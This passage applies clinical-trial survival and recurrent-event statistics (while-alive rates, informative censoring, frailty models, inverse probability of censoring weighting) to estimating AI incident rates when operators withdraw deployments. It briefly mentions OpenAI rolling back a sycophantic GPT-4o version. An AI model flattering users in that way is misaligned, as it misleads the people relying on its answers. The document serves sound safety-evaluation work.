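The choice also affects comparisons between treatments. In another of the agency's examples, a drug halves every patient's hospitalization rate and keeps the sickest patient alive for three years instead of one and a half. The average of individual rates falls by the full 50%, but the pooled rate falls by only 30%, because the drug adds time from the patient who is hospitalized most often. Conversely, in simulations the agency reviewed, a drug that increased deaths looked better at preventing hospitalizations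 than it was. An AI system whose worst deployments are shut down soonest could look safer per month of service for the same reason.

The European Medicines Agency accepted the proposed measures for diseases in which deaths are rare. Where deaths are common, it did not agree that the pooled rate was an appropriate target. It preferred separate estimates of a drug's effect on the yearly event rate while patients are alive and of its effect on death. The agency's *Overview of comments received on 'Treatment effect measures'* (2020) adds that its final opinion mentions a two-step approach that assesses mortality first. The equivalent for AI would be to publish withdrawals next to the in-service rate. The example would then be reported as 0.5 incidents per month in service, with half of all deployments withdrawn within six weeks.

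Statisticians call rates of this kind while-alive rates, because they relate the number of events to the time in which events were possible. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) gives the main argument for them, which is that they do not reward a treatment merely for shortening survival. Ragni, Martinussen and Scheike (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Patient-Weighted While-Alive Estimand*, distinguish the two versions as

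$$\text{exposure-weighted: } \frac{E[N(\tau)]}{E[\min(D,\tau)]}, \qquad \text{patient-weighted: } E\!\left[\frac{N(\tau)}{\min(D,\tau)}\right].$$

Ragni and colleagues note that early deaths skew the patient-weighted version, and withdrawal at the first incident is an extreme case. A deployment withdrawn after one day has a rate of 30 incidents a month, and one withdrawn after an hour has a rate of 720. In the running example, the expected value of the patient-weighted rate is infinite. Rounding very short records up to a day would reduce it to 2.3 a month, and rounding them up to an hour would give 3.8, so the result would depend mostly on how precisely time was recorded. The exposure-weighted rate is 0.5 a month with either rounding or none.

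The statistician Stephen Senn raised a related objection to the agency's preference for equal weights, in a comment the agency published. He pointed out that if estimates from short records have more than three times the variance of those from long records, an equally weighted average of the two is less precise than the estimate from the long records alone. The agency had already answered in its draft that high variability may simply mean more data are needed, and that patients with short follow-up provide information about deaths. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration called both rates problematic for comparing hospitalizations when the treatments differ in time to death. The same concern applies to comparing two AI systems that operators withdraw at different speeds.

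If the policy is to withdraw a deployment at its first incident, the exposure-weighted rate together with the timing of withdrawals seems the better choice. The patient-weighted rate would be more useful where operators tolerate several incidents and every deployment runs for at least a few months.

### Withdrawals and lapses in reporting

Researchers who study cause and effect often define their target as what would happen if nothing ever cut observation short. Wen, Sarvet and Young (2025) argue in *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* that this is unnecessary. They compare two well-defined probabilities of surviving under the same treatment, one if every event that ends observation were eliminated and the other if those events happened as usual. The two probabilities are equal if nobody's observation ends early, or if the events that end observation have no direct effect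 on survival.

Wen and colleagues classify censoring events by whether eliminating them is part of the research question. Those that are not part of it are called nuisance censoring events. For example, researchers in a drug trial may lose touch with a patient who moves abroad, but the patient still lives or dies, and a national death register might show which. Stopping the drug is a non-nuisance censoring event when researchers ask how patients would fare if all of them kept taking it.

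Wen and colleagues simulated a study in which the event that ended observation also lowered the chance of survival. The probability of survival if those events were prevented therefore differed from the probability with them left in place, and the gap was wider when 56% of observations ended early than when 28% did. A standard method estimated the first probability almost exactly, at 0.393 against a true value of 0.392 at the last time point. A researcher who wanted the second would have had an accurate estimate of the wrong probability. Wen and colleagues call this identity slippage.

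For AI systems, the distinction separates withdrawals from lapses in reporting. Withdrawing a system ends its incidents. If a customer only stops sending reports, the system keeps running and having incidents, which someone might still find in the customer's own logs. ICH's training material similarly classes death and stopping treatment as intercurrent events, but loss to follow-up as missing data.

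Confusing a withdrawal with a lapse in reporting can produce large errors. Suppose a customer keeps the example system running all year but stops reporting after three months. On average, the record will contain 1.5 incidents and omit 4.5. An analyst who mistakes the silence for a withdrawal will put the year's harm at 1.5 incidents instead of 6. If customers instead withdrew the system at its first incident, an analyst who assumes they only stopped reporting will add five nonexistent incidents per deployment.

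How to treat a withdrawal depends on the question. For a count of incidents under the withdrawal policy, a withdrawal is not censoring, because the number of later incidents is known to be zero. It is a non-nuisance censoring event if the question is what the system would have done in a hypothetical case without withdrawals. A reporting lapse is a nuisance censoring event for both questions.

A reporting lapse given that label can still bias the estimate. If the developer fixes faults only when customers report them, a lapse could raise the incident rate. A badly run site might also both neglect its reports and have more incidents. Wen and colleagues give conditions for estimating survival with censoring events left in place, but these conditions fail if the events affect the outcome or share unmeasured causes with it.

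### Is "if kept running" a sensible question?

One objection to the figure of 6 is that no operator or regulator would leave a system running for a year while it injured someone every two months. The European Medicines Agency has a similar concern about drug trials, where it sees no reason to suppose that a patient who stopped treatment because of severe toxicity would have continued outside the trial. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (2022) adds that estimating effects with the competing event eliminated requires stronger assumptions than estimating total effects, and gives results that can be hard to interpret.

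The yearly total of 6 in the example depends on strong assumptions, because every deployment leaves service at its first incident and the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. The total would be 3.5 if users became more careful and the rate halved after the first incident, or 11 if the first incident was a sign of lasting damage and the rate doubled. All three totals fit the records equally well.

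Even so, it is easier to imagine no withdrawal than no death, because the operator could have decided differently. The analyst has to specify the alternative, including who would have used the system, under what supervision and with which patches. *tteICE* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, defines the hypothetical strategy as restricting intercurrent events in certain ways. This definition allows smaller changes than a full year without withdrawal, such as one more month in service, which would have added about 0.5 incidents if the rate had not changed.

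The question matters most when someone might run the system again. A developer that wants to re-release a withdrawn model can't rely on an incident count that the old withdrawal policy kept low, and neither can a company that builds the same model into a different product. Both need to know how often incidents would occur in continued use, although the company would also have to allow for its own users and conditions.

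The rate if kept running also matters for judging whether a withdrawal was warranted. The benefit of suspending Cruise's driverless permits, for instance, depends on what its cars would have done in the months that followed. In the example, the policy prevents five incidents per deployment by giving up ten months of service, or one incident for every two months given up. For the safer system, with 0.05 incidents a month, it prevents one incident for every twenty months given up. Whether either withdrawal is worthwhile depends on how serious the incidents are and how much people need the service. The yearly counts under the policy, 1.0 and 0.45, differ only by a factor of about two, although withdrawing the first system prevents ten times as many incidents per month of lost service.

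## When withdrawal biases a rate, and by how much

To estimate the incident rate that systems would have if kept running, an analyst must use the deployments still in service to represent those the operator has withdrawn. This biases the estimate if the two groups differ in ways the analysis ignores. The bias can be zero or exceed half the true rate, depending on how much deployments differ from one another and how strongly withdrawal correlates with those differences.

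### A fleet with two kinds of deployment

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 deployments of one system. Half average 0.1 incidents a month and half average 1.0, perhaps because the sites differ, and these rates stay constant. The operator withdraws each deployment at its first incident, and the study ends after 12 months. If all the deployments kept running, the average would be 0.55 incidents per deployment per month.

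The low-rate deployments run for an average of 7.0 months, and 349 of the 500 have an incident. The high-rate deployments run for an average of one month, and practically all of them have an incident. Dividing total incidents by total exposure gives

$$\frac{349 + 500}{3{,}494 + 500} = \frac{849}{3{,}994} \approx 0.213.$$

The estimate of 0.213 is 61% below the true average because the high-rate half of the fleet accounts for only an eighth of the exposure. It is the correct in-service rate under this withdrawal policy, but it underestimates the rate the fleet would have if every system were kept running.

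An analyst who knows which half each deployment belongs to can divide incidents by exposure within each half, which gives 349/3,494, or 0.1, and 500/500, or 1.0. Averaging these rates, weighted by each half's share of the original fleet, recovers 0.55.

Without that information, the analyst would see a rate that falls month by month.

| Month | Low-rate deployments in service | High-rate deployments in service | Current incidents per deployment-month |
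|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 274 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 151 | 0 | 0.10 |

By month 3 the rate has dropped from 0.55 to about 0.16, although no deployment has become safer. The operator has removed 95% of the high-rate deployments and only 26% of the others.

The start of the record is the least distorted part. Dividing incidents by exposure gives 0.53 for the first week and 0.46 for the first month. An analyst who suspects this kind of sorting could therefore use only the early data, but would have fewer incidents to work with and would have to assume that new deployments are as incident-prone as older ones.

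Sorting also occurs in real machines. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, examined the times between failures of air-conditioning systems on jet airplanes. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall as the time since the last failure grew, although the data for each airplane fitted a constant rate. The pooled rate fell because the airplanes had different rates, and the longest intervals without a failure came mostly from the most reliable ones.

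Statisticians later refitted these data, which covered 17 systems on Boeing 720s, with a model that allowed both for differences between airplanes and for aging. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, reports that the airplanes differed, with a frailty variance of about 0.11 when the average frailty is 1. The failure rate of the individual systems rose slightly with age, despite the apparent improvement in the pooled data.

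In the two-class fleet, the size of the bias depends on the gap between the two rates and on how many incidents the operator tolerates. Each row below assumes a true average of 0.55 and a 12-month study.

| Rates in the two halves | When the operator withdraws a deployment | Pooled estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | First incident | 0.55 | None |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | First incident | 0.51 | −7% |
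| 0.1 and 1.0 | First incident | 0.213 | −61% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | Second incident | 0.246 | −55% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | Fifth incident | 0.365 | −34% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | Never | 0.55 | None |

A moderate difference in rates causes a small error, but a tenfold difference causes a large error that shrinks slowly as the operator becomes more tolerant.

There is a simple formula for withdrawal at the first incident with no time limit. A deployment with rate $\lambda_i$ then runs for $1/\lambda_i$ months on average, so for $m$ deployments the pooled estimate tends to the harmonic mean of their rates:

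$$\frac{m}{\sum_i 1/\lambda_i}.$$

For rates of 0.1 and 1.0 per month, the estimated rate is 0.18. The 12-month limit raises it to 0.213 by cutting short the longest records, which belong to the low-rate half.

### The independence condition

The general condition for avoiding this bias concerns the intensity, the momentary rate given the record so far. Among deployments with the same recorded history, those still under observation must have the same intensity as all of them would have had without censoring. With $C$ as the time when observation ends, this is

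$$\lambda(t \mid \text{record before } t,\; C \ge t) = \lambda(t \mid \text{record before } t).$$

The two-class fleet meets this condition, even though its pooled rate is far off. At month 3, every deployment without an incident is still in service, so the observed rate of 0.16 is exactly the intensity for deployments with that history. The other 605 deployments have had an incident and are out of service. If they were still running, they would average 0.81 incidents a month, and including them would bring the fleet's marginal rate back to 0.55.

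Estimating the marginal rate directly requires a stronger condition, as Cook, Lawless and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Estimation of Mean Functions and Treatment Effects for Recurrent Event*, explain. The end of observation must be completely independent of the incident process, so that at every moment the deployments under observation have the same average rate as the whole fleet:

$$E[dN(t) \mid C \ge t] = E[dN(t)].$$

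Here $dN(t)$ is the number of incidents in a very short interval at time $t$. Event-dependent censoring can violate this condition even when it satisfies the condition for intensities. Cook and colleagues studied the problem because of a trial of 380 women with breast cancer that had spread to their bones. The women could have repeated fractures and other complications, and some who were still alive may have left the trial for reasons related to those complications.

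The standard estimate of the marginal count divides the incidents at each moment by the number of deployments in service and adds up the results. For the two-class fleet, this gives 1.9 incidents per deployment over the year. If the operator had kept every deployment running, there would have been 6.6 per deployment.

#### Why the likelihood stays valid

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantities. An analyst who writes it in terms of a correct intensity can ignore the withdrawal rule if withdrawals depend only on what is in the record.

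To see why, divide the year into very short steps, as Lindqvist does. In each step a deployment either has an incident or doesn't, with a probability that depends on its record. Suppose the operator then decides whether to withdraw it, using only that record. The probability of the whole history is a product of incident terms and withdrawal terms. The withdrawal terms don't contain the unknown incident rate, so they are the same for every candidate value of it and have no influence on which value fits best. This leaves

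$$L = \left\{\prod_{j=1}^{n} \lambda(t_j \mid \text{record})\right\} \exp\left\{-\int_0^{C} \lambda(u \mid \text{record})\,du\right\},$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the times of the incidents.

If the rate is constant and the same everywhere, the likelihood reduces to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$, where $n$ is the number of incidents and $T$ is the total exposure. For the five warehouses it is $\lambda^5 e^{-40\lambda}$, which peaks at $\lambda = 0.125$ per month. Withdrawing warehouse D after its second collision doesn't change this calculation, because both collisions were in the record. Withdrawing warehouse E might change it, because the staff acted on something the log did not contain.

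The intensity in the likelihood also has to be correct. A constant-rate model is wrong for the two-class fleet, and its likelihood peaks at 0.213. A better model lets each deployment have its own frailty. If frailties follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with mean 1 and variance $\varphi$, Lindqvist's likelihood implies that a deployment with $n$ incidents in $t$ months has an intensity of

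$$\lambda\,\frac{1 + \varphi n}{1 + \varphi\lambda t}.$$

For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.2 per month and $\varphi$ be 1. After three months, a deployment without incidents has an intensity of 0.125, while one with two incidents has 0.375. If the operator withdraws many deployments after their second incident, fewer deployments with two incidents remain, but their intensity is still 0.375. The model can therefore use them to estimate the incident rate the withdrawn ones would have had.

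Lindqvist adds that separating frailty from other explanations requires several events per system. The two-class fleet never has a second incident in the same deployment, so its data fit two accounts equally well. In one, the deployments differ but each has a constant rate, which implies 6.6 incidents over the year if kept running. In the other, all deployments are identical and become safer with age, which implies 1.9. The likelihood is valid under both models but can't distinguish between them.

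Even so, analysts often prefer the marginal rate. Cook and colleagues argue that adjusting for past events can hide part of a treatment's effect, because the treatment also influences those events. Comparing two AI systems only among deployments with equal numbers of past incidents would also hide some of the difference between them. In *Treatment effect measures for recurrent event endpoints*, Furberg (2023) also recommends marginal models for drug trials but warns that they rely heavily on independent censoring.

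#### Two versions of the condition

For events that happen once, statisticians have proposed many versions of the independence assumption. Overgaard and Hansen (2019) compared eight of them in *On the assumption of independent right censoring* and found that they amount to two requirements, which they call identifiability and representativity.

Identifiability means that systems about to have their first incident are as likely as other systems to still be under observation. This is the weakest assumption under which the standard estimates of survival are correct in large samples. Representativity is the stronger assumption that systems withdrawn at any given time have the same risk of a later incident as those that stay in service.

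Lawless and Cook prove that, for a first failure, the observed failure rate matches the rate for everyone if the subjects lost so far have, on average, the same rate as those who remain. Subjects lost early could still differ from those lost late, as long as the differences cancel out. An estimate for the whole fleet could therefore be correct but misleading about the systems that the operator withdrew in the first month, which matters when a developer wants to bring back particular systems.

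### When a hidden factor drives both incidents and withdrawals

Staff may withdraw a system before it has had any incident because they notice a problem that makes incidents more likely. Lawless and Cook use a simple model to work out how far such withdrawals lower the observed rate of first failures. They apply the model to patients and other subjects lost to follow-up, and the version below covers withdrawn AI systems.

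Each deployment has an unobserved frailty $U$, which follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\varphi$. Its rate of first incidents is $U\lambda$, and its rate of withdrawal before any incident is $U\alpha$. A deployment with twice the average frailty is therefore twice as likely to have an incident in the next week and twice as likely to be withdrawn.

If a deployment's frailty is $u$, the probability that it is still in service without an incident at time $t$ is

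$$e^{-u(\lambda+\alpha)t}.$$

This probability falls faster for large $u$, so the average frailty of the remaining deployments declines. To find that average, weight each value of $u$ by the probability of remaining. With $s = (\lambda+\alpha)t$, the gamma distribution gives

$$E[U \mid \text{still in service}] = \frac{E[U e^{-Us}]}{E[e^{-Us}]} = \frac{(1+\varphi s)^{-1/\varphi - 1}}{(1+\varphi s)^{-1/\varphi}} = \frac{1}{1+\varphi s}.$$

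Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the observed hazard, the rate of first incidents among deployments that have had none and are still in service:

$$\lambda_{\text{observed}}(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\varphi(\lambda+\alpha)t}.$$

Without withdrawals, $\alpha$ is zero and the hazard is

$$\lambda_{\text{no withdrawal}}(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\varphi\lambda t}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ per month and $\varphi = 1$, the observed hazard and the hazard without withdrawals both start at 0.2 per month. At 12 months the observed hazard is $0.2/7$, or 0.029, and the hazard without withdrawals is $0.2/3.4$, or 0.059. Most of the decline in the observed hazard would occur even without withdrawals, because the frailest deployments have their first incident early and no longer count as incident-free. Informative censoring roughly halves the hazard that remains at 12 months.

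The error accumulates over the year. Without withdrawals, 71% of deployments would have an incident within 12 months. An analyst who treated the withdrawals as uninformative would estimate 54%, even with unlimited data.

The bias disappears if $\varphi$ is zero, since all deployments are then equally frail. With the variance of 0.11 that Lindqvist reports for the air-conditioning systems, and the same incident and withdrawal rates as before, the observed hazard at 12 months would be 0.120, which is 24% below the correct value of 0.158. With a variance of 1, it would be 51% too low.

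The formula also implies that, at the moment of withdrawal, the withdrawn systems have an incident rate $1+\varphi$ times that of the systems that stay in service, or twice as high if the variance $\varphi$ is 1. A developer that plans to switch them back on should expect a higher incident rate from them than from the systems that stayed in service.

To make the calculation easy, Lawless and Cook assume that a hidden factor affects failure and loss in exactly the same proportion, which they call implausible in most applications. In principle, an analyst could estimate $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ from censored data. But they warn against reading a small estimate of $\varphi$ as evidence of independent censoring, because the model also assumes that a subject's failure rate doesn't change after loss, and the censored data cannot test this. For instance, an AI system's failure rate might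 change if it moves to another customer after withdrawal and faces different users there.

### Three triggers of withdrawal

Whether an analyst can remove the bias depends on what prompted the withdrawals and whether that information is in the data. The trigger may be a recorded incident, a recorded warning or an unrecorded warning.

#### Recorded incidents

If an operator withdraws systems only because of logged incidents, the independence condition for intensities holds. The pooled rate can still be badly wrong, but the log contains what the analyst needs to model the withdrawals. *Nonparametric efficient causal estimation of the intervention-specific expected number of recurrent events* states the requirement in general form. Censoring may depend on the full observed history, but not on any history it has hidden.

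*Graphical criteria for the identification of marginal causal effects* (2022) shows that the intensities of the uncensored process can be recovered from the censored record if censoring is independent, but its results also rely on a positivity assumption. For AI systems, positivity means that no incident history may make withdrawal certain. An operator that withdraws every deployment at its first incident violates this assumption, and so does a regulator that suspends a whole fleet after one collision.

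The log must also record whatever made an incident serious enough to act on, such as the severity of an injury. If it only counts incidents, the bias depends on whether severe incidents predict further incidents better than minor ones do.

#### Recorded warnings

A warning can be a near miss, a user complaint, a failed audit or an automatic alert. The same situation arises in medical studies when a patient's condition affects whether they stay in the study. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, gives the example of tumor grade, which can affect both how long cancer patients live and whether researchers lose contact with them. If loss of contact is unrelated to survival among patients with the same grade, comparing patients within each grade removes the bias.

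In the warehouse robot example, suppose that half the sites have reflective floors and 1.0 collisions a month, while the others have 0.1. The operator leaves robots in service after collisions, but it inspects the floors and withdraws robots from the reflective sites at a rate of 0.5 per month, so they run for about two months on average. The other sites run for the full year. A pair of sites, one of each kind, has about 3.2 collisions in 14 months of operation, which gives a pooled rate of 0.228 a month, compared with a true average of 0.55.

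If the inspection results are in the data, the analyst can calculate the rate for each type of floor and average the two. Here, 1.0 and 0.1 again average to 0.55. When there are many kinds of warning and they change over time, reweighting the systems that remain may be more practical. In a simulation in *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events* (2026), a standard method was severely biased when censoring depended on a recorded trait, and weighting made it approximately unbiased.

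The operator has to record warnings for every deployment, including those it keeps in service. If inspectors write a report only when they recommend withdrawal, the analyst can't identify the deployments that had the same problem and stayed in service. The records also need dates, because a withdrawal can depend only on warnings that came before it.

Lawless and Cook also caution that a model that includes such information may no longer answer the original question. Suppose a new version of the robot's software causes more hard braking, and hard braking leads to collisions. An analyst who compares the old and new versions only among sites with equal amounts of hard braking will miss much of the harm the new version causes. The analyst should use warning signs such as hard braking to correct for withdrawals, without holding them equal when comparing the versions.

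#### Unrecorded warnings

Warehouse E falls into this category if nobody recorded what its staff saw before they had the robots withdrawn. According to *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026), informative censoring in medicine usually has this form, in which a hidden factor affects both the event and the time of censoring.

The reflective floors example shows why the data can't correct this. Without the inspection results, the analyst has only the pooled rate of 0.228 and a list of sites with different lengths of service. Some sites with short records had several collisions, a hint that the withdrawals were not random. But other sites left before their first collision, and the analyst can't tell from the log whether they were dangerous or safe. The analyst can fill this gap with assumptions, but the same log would be compatible with other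 assumptions that lead to different rates.

Whether the bias from a withdrawal can be corrected can depend on who is analyzing it. OpenAI relied on internal signals and user feedback when it rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could store and analyze these warnings, but anyone working from public incident reports would not have had them. A developer that publishes the dates of its withdrawals and what prompted them could therefore let outsiders correct a bias that they otherwise couldn't.

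### When the bias runs upward

Withdrawal makes the estimated rate too low if the most dangerous systems leave first, and too high if the safest do. In Lawless and Cook's calculations for failure times, the direction of the bias depended on whether the subjects lost to follow-up were at higher or lower risk than the others, and the bias grew with the proportion lost.

An AI developer might move its best-run sites to a new version first. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robots kept the reflective sites on the old version for the whole year and moved the others to a new version at a rate of 0.5 per month. The pooled rate for the old version would be 0.87 collisions per month instead of 0.55.

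The estimate can also be too high if a safer period follows an incident. In the previous section's example, halving the rate after the first incident reduced the expected total for a full year to 3.5, or 0.29 a month. An operator that withdraws the system at the first incident would observe it only while the rate is 0.5 a month. Cook and colleagues found a small bias in this direction in one simulation, in which events were less likely soon after a previous event.

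#### Stopping at the k-th incident

The choice of calculation can also push the estimate upward, even if all systems are identical. Suppose an operator decides beforehand to withdraw a single deployment at its $k$-th incident, which occurs after $T$ months. The obvious estimate of the rate is $k/T$. For a constant rate $\lambda$, the average of $1/T$ over many repetitions is $\lambda/(k-1)$, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{k}{T}\right] = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\lambda.$$

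On average, the estimate is twice the true rate if the operator stops at the second incident ($k = 2$), and 11% too high if the operator stops at the tenth ($k = 10$). If the operator stops at the first incident, the average is infinite because a few very early incidents produce enormous estimates, and the median estimate is 1.44 times the true rate.

Ingargiola, in a notebook on estimating rates from waiting times, shows that the unbiased estimate is

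$$\hat\lambda = \frac{k-1}{T}.$$

This amounts to leaving out the incident that triggered the withdrawal, since the stopping rule guaranteed its presence. It works for $k$ of 2 or more, but for $k = 1$ it would give zero whatever the data.

If warehouse D had followed such a rule, its two collisions in three months would give a rate of 0.33 per month instead of 0.67. The plain average across the five warehouses would drop from 0.183 to 0.117, close to the pooled rate of 0.125. Stopping right after a collision could therefore explain most of the gap between the plain average and the pooled rate.

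Pooling nearly removes this bias when all deployments have the same rate. For $m$ deployments, each withdrawn at its $k$-th incident, total incidents divided by total exposure overstates the rate by a factor of only

$$\frac{mk}{mk-1}.$$

If 50 deployments are each withdrawn at their first incident, the estimated rate is too high by a factor of 50/49 on average, or about 2%. Subtracting one incident from the fleet's total corrects this bias. Subtracting one for each deployment would leave no incidents.

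#### Reporting only the period before a withdrawal

Reports about withdrawn systems often concentrate on the period shortly before withdrawal. If an incident triggered the withdrawal, that period necessarily contains at least one. Suppose a system averages 0.1 incidents a month and its operator withdraws it after an unusually severe one. The month ending with that incident will contain 1.1 incidents on average, the trigger plus the usual 0.1, which is eleven times the system's true rate.

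A milder version of this error arises when an analyst studies withdrawn systems from launch to withdrawal and omits those still in service. In the two-class fleet, the low-rate deployments that the operator withdrew during the year had 349 incidents in 1,687 months. Their apparent rate is 0.207 per month, about twice their true rate of 0.1, because the omitted deployments happened to have no incidents. If the operator later returned the withdrawn deployments to service, their rate would probably seem to halve even without any repair, through regression to the mean.

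#### Both errors in one fleet

The same records can give an estimate that is too low or too high, depending on how the rate is calculated. Suppose the operator of the two-class fleet withdraws each deployment at its third incident or after 12 months, whichever comes first. The true average rate is 0.55, but the pooled rate is 0.285 because the high-rate deployments leave early and contribute less observation time. The plain average of the individual rates is 0.81. It gives every deployment equal weight but overstates the rates of those that stopped at an incident.

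The correction for stopping at the $k$-th incident can be used in an equally weighted average of the deployments' rates. The analyst divides two by the months in service for each deployment that reached its third incident, and divides the number of incidents by 12 for each of the others. The expected average is exactly 0.55, even though the analyst doesn't know which deployments belong to which half.

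This calculation requires a constant rate within each deployment and a withdrawal rule that the operator fixed in advance and applied to every deployment. The rule must also allow enough incidents before withdrawal. If the operator withdraws each deployment at its first incident, every deployment contributes zero to the average. If withdrawal comes at the second incident, the average is unbiased, but its variance is infinite because the first two incidents can both happen very early.

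## Reweighting the systems that remain in service

If an operator's withdrawals depend only on what is in its log, the deployments that stay in service can represent withdrawn ones with the same record. Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) therefore gives more weight to remaining deployments that were less likely to remain. It estimates the incident rate the fleet would have had if every system had kept running. IPCW requires a description of how the operator decides to withdraw systems, which the operator is more likely to know than how incidents arise, the description a frailty model requires.

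### A fleet of 40 deployments

Suppose 20 of 40 deployments have an incident in month 1, and the operator withdraws 10 of those 20. In month 2, deployments with an earlier incident average 0.4 incidents each and the others average 0.1. If all 40 were still running, they would have 10 incidents, or 0.25 per deployment. The 30 that remain have 6 incidents, or 0.20 per deployment.

The log shows that half of the deployments with an incident stayed in service. Each of these ten survivors therefore had a probability of 1/2 of remaining and gets a weight of 2, so that it also represents one withdrawn deployment. The 20 deployments without an incident were certain to remain and get a weight of 1. The weighted rate is

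$$\frac{10 \times 2 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 1 \times 0.1}{10 \times 2 + 20 \times 1} = \frac{10}{40} = 0.25.$$

If the ten deployments still in service resemble the ten that were withdrawn, the analyst doesn't need to know why some deployments are more incident-prone than others.

The probabilities multiply over time. Suppose the operator also withdraws half of the deployments that have an incident in month 2. At the start of month 3 the fleet looks like this:

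| Months with an incident | Number if none had been withdrawn | Number in service | Probability of remaining | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 only | 12 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 only | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 27 | | | 40 |

The weights restore the original mix of histories. If deployments with two, one and no earlier incidents average 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 incidents in month 3, the weighted rate for that month is 0.325, which is correct, while the unweighted rate is 0.222. Over the three months, the unweighted total is 0.92 incidents per deployment, below the true total of 1.075.

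### The general calculation

Real withdrawal decisions depend on more than one fact, so the analyst usually has to estimate the probabilities with a regression. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual procedure for clinical trials, where patients may stop or switch treatment. The steps below apply it to AI systems.

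First, the analyst divides the follow-up into short periods and makes one row of data for each deployment in each period it was in service. A logistic regression on all these rows then estimates $p_i(s)$, the probability that the operator withdraws deployment $i$ in period $s$, given its record up to then. A simple model might be

$$\ln\frac{p_i(s)}{1-p_i(s)} = -4 + 2 \times (\text{incident in the past month}) + 1 \times (\text{press coverage in the past month}),$$

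where each term in brackets is 1 or 0. The probability of withdrawal would be 1.8% after a quiet month, 11.9% after a month with an incident and 26.9% after a month with an incident that reached the press.

Second, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of not being withdrawn to get the probability of still being in service at time $t$:

$$G_i(t) = \prod_{s<t}\{1-p_i(s)\}.$$

For a deployment that went through one month of each kind, this is $0.982 \times 0.881 \times 0.731 = 0.632$. Its weight is $1/0.632$, or 1.58.

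Third, the analyst uses the weights to estimate the rate. Let $Y_i(t)$ be 1 if deployment $i$ is under observation at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $dN_i(t)$ be its incidents at that moment, and let $d\mu(t)$ be the expected number per deployment in the whole fleet. Cook and colleagues use the estimating equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{Y_i(t)}{G_i(t)}\{dN_i(t) - d\mu(t)\} = 0.$$

Among deployments with the same record, $Y_i(t)$ averages $G_i(t)$, so the ratio averages 1 and each kind of record regains its original share. This requires the independence condition for intensities. Solving the equation and adding up the results over time gives the weighted Nelson-Aalen estimator:

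$$\hat\mu(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\sum_i Y_i(s)\,dN_i(s)/\hat G_i(s)}{\sum_i Y_i(s)/\hat G_i(s)}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the standard estimate of the marginal count.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stabilized weights to improve precision. These replace the 1 in $1/G_i(t)$ with the probability of remaining in service calculated without the deployment's record. For the rate of a single fleet, that probability is the same for every deployment at a given time, so it cancels out of the formula above. Stabilizing can make a difference in a regression that compares several versions.

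Cook and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for confidence intervals. In a fleet, this means repeatedly drawing whole deployments at random with replacement, redoing the entire calculation on each sample, and measuring how much the results vary.

### Results for simulated and real patients

Cook and colleagues tested the weights on simulated data with a true average of two events per subject in a year. Each of the first four events raised the rate of further events by half, and every event raised the rate of censoring by half. Censoring ended follow-up for 50% of subjects before the end of the year. The table gives the average error and the standard error over 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 subjects each.

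| Estimator | Bias without weights | Bias with weights | Standard error without weights | Standard error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson-Aalen | −0.148 | −0.029 | 0.103 | 0.120 |
| Pepe | −0.230 | −0.041 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Aalen-Johansen | −0.023 | −0.023 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The Pepe estimator separately estimates how long subjects take to reach their first event, their second and so on, then combines these estimates into an average count. The Aalen-Johansen estimator follows subjects as they move from one event count to the next. It did well without weights because both the event rate and the censoring rate in this simulation depended on the event count. When the risk of the next event depended on the time since the last one, its bias was −0.048 without weights and −0.017 with them.

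For the Nelson-Aalen estimator, weighting removed about 80% of the bias but raised the standard error by 17%. The typical total error, which combines the two, fell by about a third, from 0.18 to 0.12. When past events had no effect on the rate of further events, the unweighted Nelson-Aalen estimator was almost unbiased, even though censoring still depended on those events.

These weights came from a correct model of censoring. In another simulation, censoring could occur only within about ten weeks of an event, but the model for the weights included only the number of events. With 50% of subjects censored, weighting still shrank the Nelson-Aalen bias from −0.094 to −0.023 and the Pepe bias from −0.135 to −0.031. This modeling error is relevant to AI systems because an operator is more likely to withdraw a system soon after an incident than months later. The error is fairly mild, though, because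 the model included the event count, one of the two things that drove the censoring.

Leaving out an important factor altogether can do more damage. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* tests inverse probability weights in a method that uses genetic differences to estimate the effects of risk factors on health. When the model for the weights was wrong, weighting reduced the bias if selection depended strongly on the risk factor but increased it if the dependence was weak.

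In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, weighting performed better than simple censoring in most scenarios, including ones with an incomplete set of covariates. The exception was a case in which two sources of bias canceled out. The same could happen with AI if an operator withdraws its most dangerous sites after incidents and also moves its safest sites to a new version early. Correcting for only one of these would leave the bias from the other with nothing to offset it.

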